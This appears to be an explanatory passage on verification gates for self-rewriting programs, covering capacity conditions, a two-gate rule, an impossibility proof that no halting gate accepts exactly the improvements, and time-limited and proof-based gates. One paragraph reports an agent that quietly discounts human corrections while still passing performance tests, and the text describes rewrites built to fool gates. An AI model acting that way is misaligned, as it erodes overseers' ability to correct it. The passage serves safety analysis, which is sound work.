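The capacity condition requires the family of all rules that the program could reach through its rewrites to have a finite VC dimension. Wang and colleagues prove that the program can learn reliably from this family if and only if the condition holds. Learning reliably means that some number of examples, the same for every distribution they might come from, is enough to find, with high probability, a rule almost as good as the best in the family. A controller that may add one degree whenever this improves the fit violates the condition because the degree, though finite in each version, can grow without limit.

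In their model, the agent changes itself only when it has proved that the change raises its utility immediately. That utility may measure only how well the agent fits the data it already has, so the agent can become worse at predicting new data even when the proof is correct.

Their remedy is a *two-gate rule*. A rewrite must pass both gates:

1. The error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest difference between measured and true error that the designer expects for any rule in the permitted family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
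2. All the rules that the new version can use must belong to a family that the designer fixed in advance, with a VC dimension below a set limit. The limit may depend on the amount of training data.

Suppose ε is 0.03, τ is 0.01 and the measured error of the old rule is 0.30. The new rule must have a measured error of at most 0.23. The old rule's true error is at least 0.27 and the new one's is at most 0.26, so the rewrite lowers the true error by at least 0.01. If the program starts with a true error of 0.30 and the best rule in the family has 0.10, the program can accept at most 20 rewrites.

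Because ε covers every rule in the family at once, the program may reuse the same validation data for all its rewrites. This takes less data than the error budget, which requires new tasks for each attempt. But the second gate blocks any rewrite that needs a richer family, however useful.

The theorems assume that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. A greenhouse controller's examples do not meet this assumption if its decisions affect tomorrow's temperature. As with the error budget, the program must not be able to weaken the gates.

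A rewrite can also make a program harder to correct without lowering its present score. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe such a case in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. Their agent learns from task rewards and from human corrections, and gradually gives less weight to the corrections. It still does its tasks well, so each step passes a performance test. They propose directly measuring how much a batch of corrections changes the agent's behaviour.

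### No gate accepts exactly the improvements

An ideal gate would accept every improvement and reject every other rewrite. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always halts can do this for all possible rewrites. The result follows from Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs, for any given gate, a rewrite that the gate misjudges.

Give a program a score of 1 if it halts on the input 0 and prints 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. A rewrite from p to q is an improvement if q has a higher score than p. Suppose some gate V always halts and accepts exactly the improvements. Let p be a program that prints 0, so its score is 0. Now write a program q that does the following:

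1. It reconstructs its own text, as any program can by Kleene's theorem.
2. It runs V to find out whether V accepts the rewrite from p to q.
3. It prints 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.

Since V always halts, q halts too. If V accepts the rewrite, q prints 0 and has the same score as p, so V has accepted a rewrite that doesn't improve the score. If V rejects it, q prints 1, so V has rejected an improvement. V is wrong in both cases, so no such gate exists.

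The proof does not depend on how the gate works. V could run tests, search for proofs up to a time limit or ask a language model. The proof also works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some two programs have different, comparable scores.

Random choices do not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and, for every rewrite, gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. If it halts after every possible series of tosses, another program can try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the rewrite if that probability is at least one half. This second gate makes no random choices and is always right, which the theorem rules out. The error budget avoids this result because it limits only wrong acceptances and lets the gate reject any number of improvements.

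Asking the gate to pick just one improvement from a list of proposals does not avoid the problem either. The list could contain only q and copies of p, where q prints 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it does not. Picking q or a copy of p is then a mistake, and picking nothing misses q, which is an improvement when it is not picked.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. A system that proposes many rewrites may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its earlier ones. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because the paper does not treat a person as a program that always halts.

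### What a time limit restores

The ideal gate becomes possible if the score itself has a time limit. For example, if an answer counts only when it arrives within 1,000 steps, the gate can run both programs for 1,000 steps and compare the results. If the list of proposals is finite and generating each one also has a time limit, the gate can check the whole list and find an improvement whenever the list contains one. Both guarantees apply to the score with the time limit.

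The program q no longer causes a contradiction. To compute the gate's verdict, q has to run the gate, which takes more than 1,000 steps because it runs programs for up to 1,000 steps. So q cannot finish in time, its score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

But a gate that is always right about the limited score can still make a program steadily worse. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of rewrites in which each program does a few more tasks quickly but fails at tasks that its predecessor did slowly. With six tasks, the chain looks like this:

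| Program | Correct within the limit | Correct but too late | Wrong | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After rewrite 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After rewrite 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After rewrite 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each rewrite speeds up one task and ruins another. The gate's limited score includes the gain but not the loss, because the ruined task's slow answer already counted as a failure. This can happen without any rewrite that runs the gate or is designed to deceive it. More data would not help, because the true score would still fall even if the error budget guaranteed with 95% confidence that every rewrite raises the limited score.

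The same could happen in a greenhouse if the gate tests each controller for one night. A rewrite that keeps the air warmer by drying out the soil would pass, but the tomatoes would suffer weeks later.

A test with a longer limit would reveal the loss. *The Self-Improvement Problem* therefore recommends using a short limit for each rewrite and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. It is still unknown how fast the true score can fall when the proposed rewrites adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

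### Improvements that a proof gate rejects

An ideal gate would accept every good rewrite and no bad ones. Either condition is easy to meet alone, by accepting everything or by rejecting everything. A proof gate such as the Gödel machine's avoids bad rewrites but can still accept some good ones. If its axiom system A is sound for target theorems, every rewrite it accepts is an improvement, but it has to miss some improvements.

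Suppose a proof gate searches for up to a million steps and rejects a rewrite if it finds no proof. Let q again print 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. A sound gate cannot accept q, so it rejects q, and q then prints 1, which makes it an improvement. A can prove this by following q step by step, but finding the proof takes more than a million steps. A gate that searched long enough would accept this q but reject another q built for the new limit.

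Even if the gate has no time limit and accepts any rewrite supplied with a valid proof, however long, it misses infinitely many improvements if A is sound. For any program r, let p be a program that runs r and prints 1 if r halts, and let the replacement for p simply print 1. The replacement is an improvement exactly when r never halts. As in the greenhouse vent example, A cannot prove every such case, because a computer could then solve the halting problem. The computer could also solve it if A missed only finitely many cases, by storing the answers to those in a list.

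A test with a limit of a million steps would accept all of these improvements, since p prints nothing in that time and the replacement prints 1 immediately. It would also accept the replacement if p would have printed 1 on the next step.
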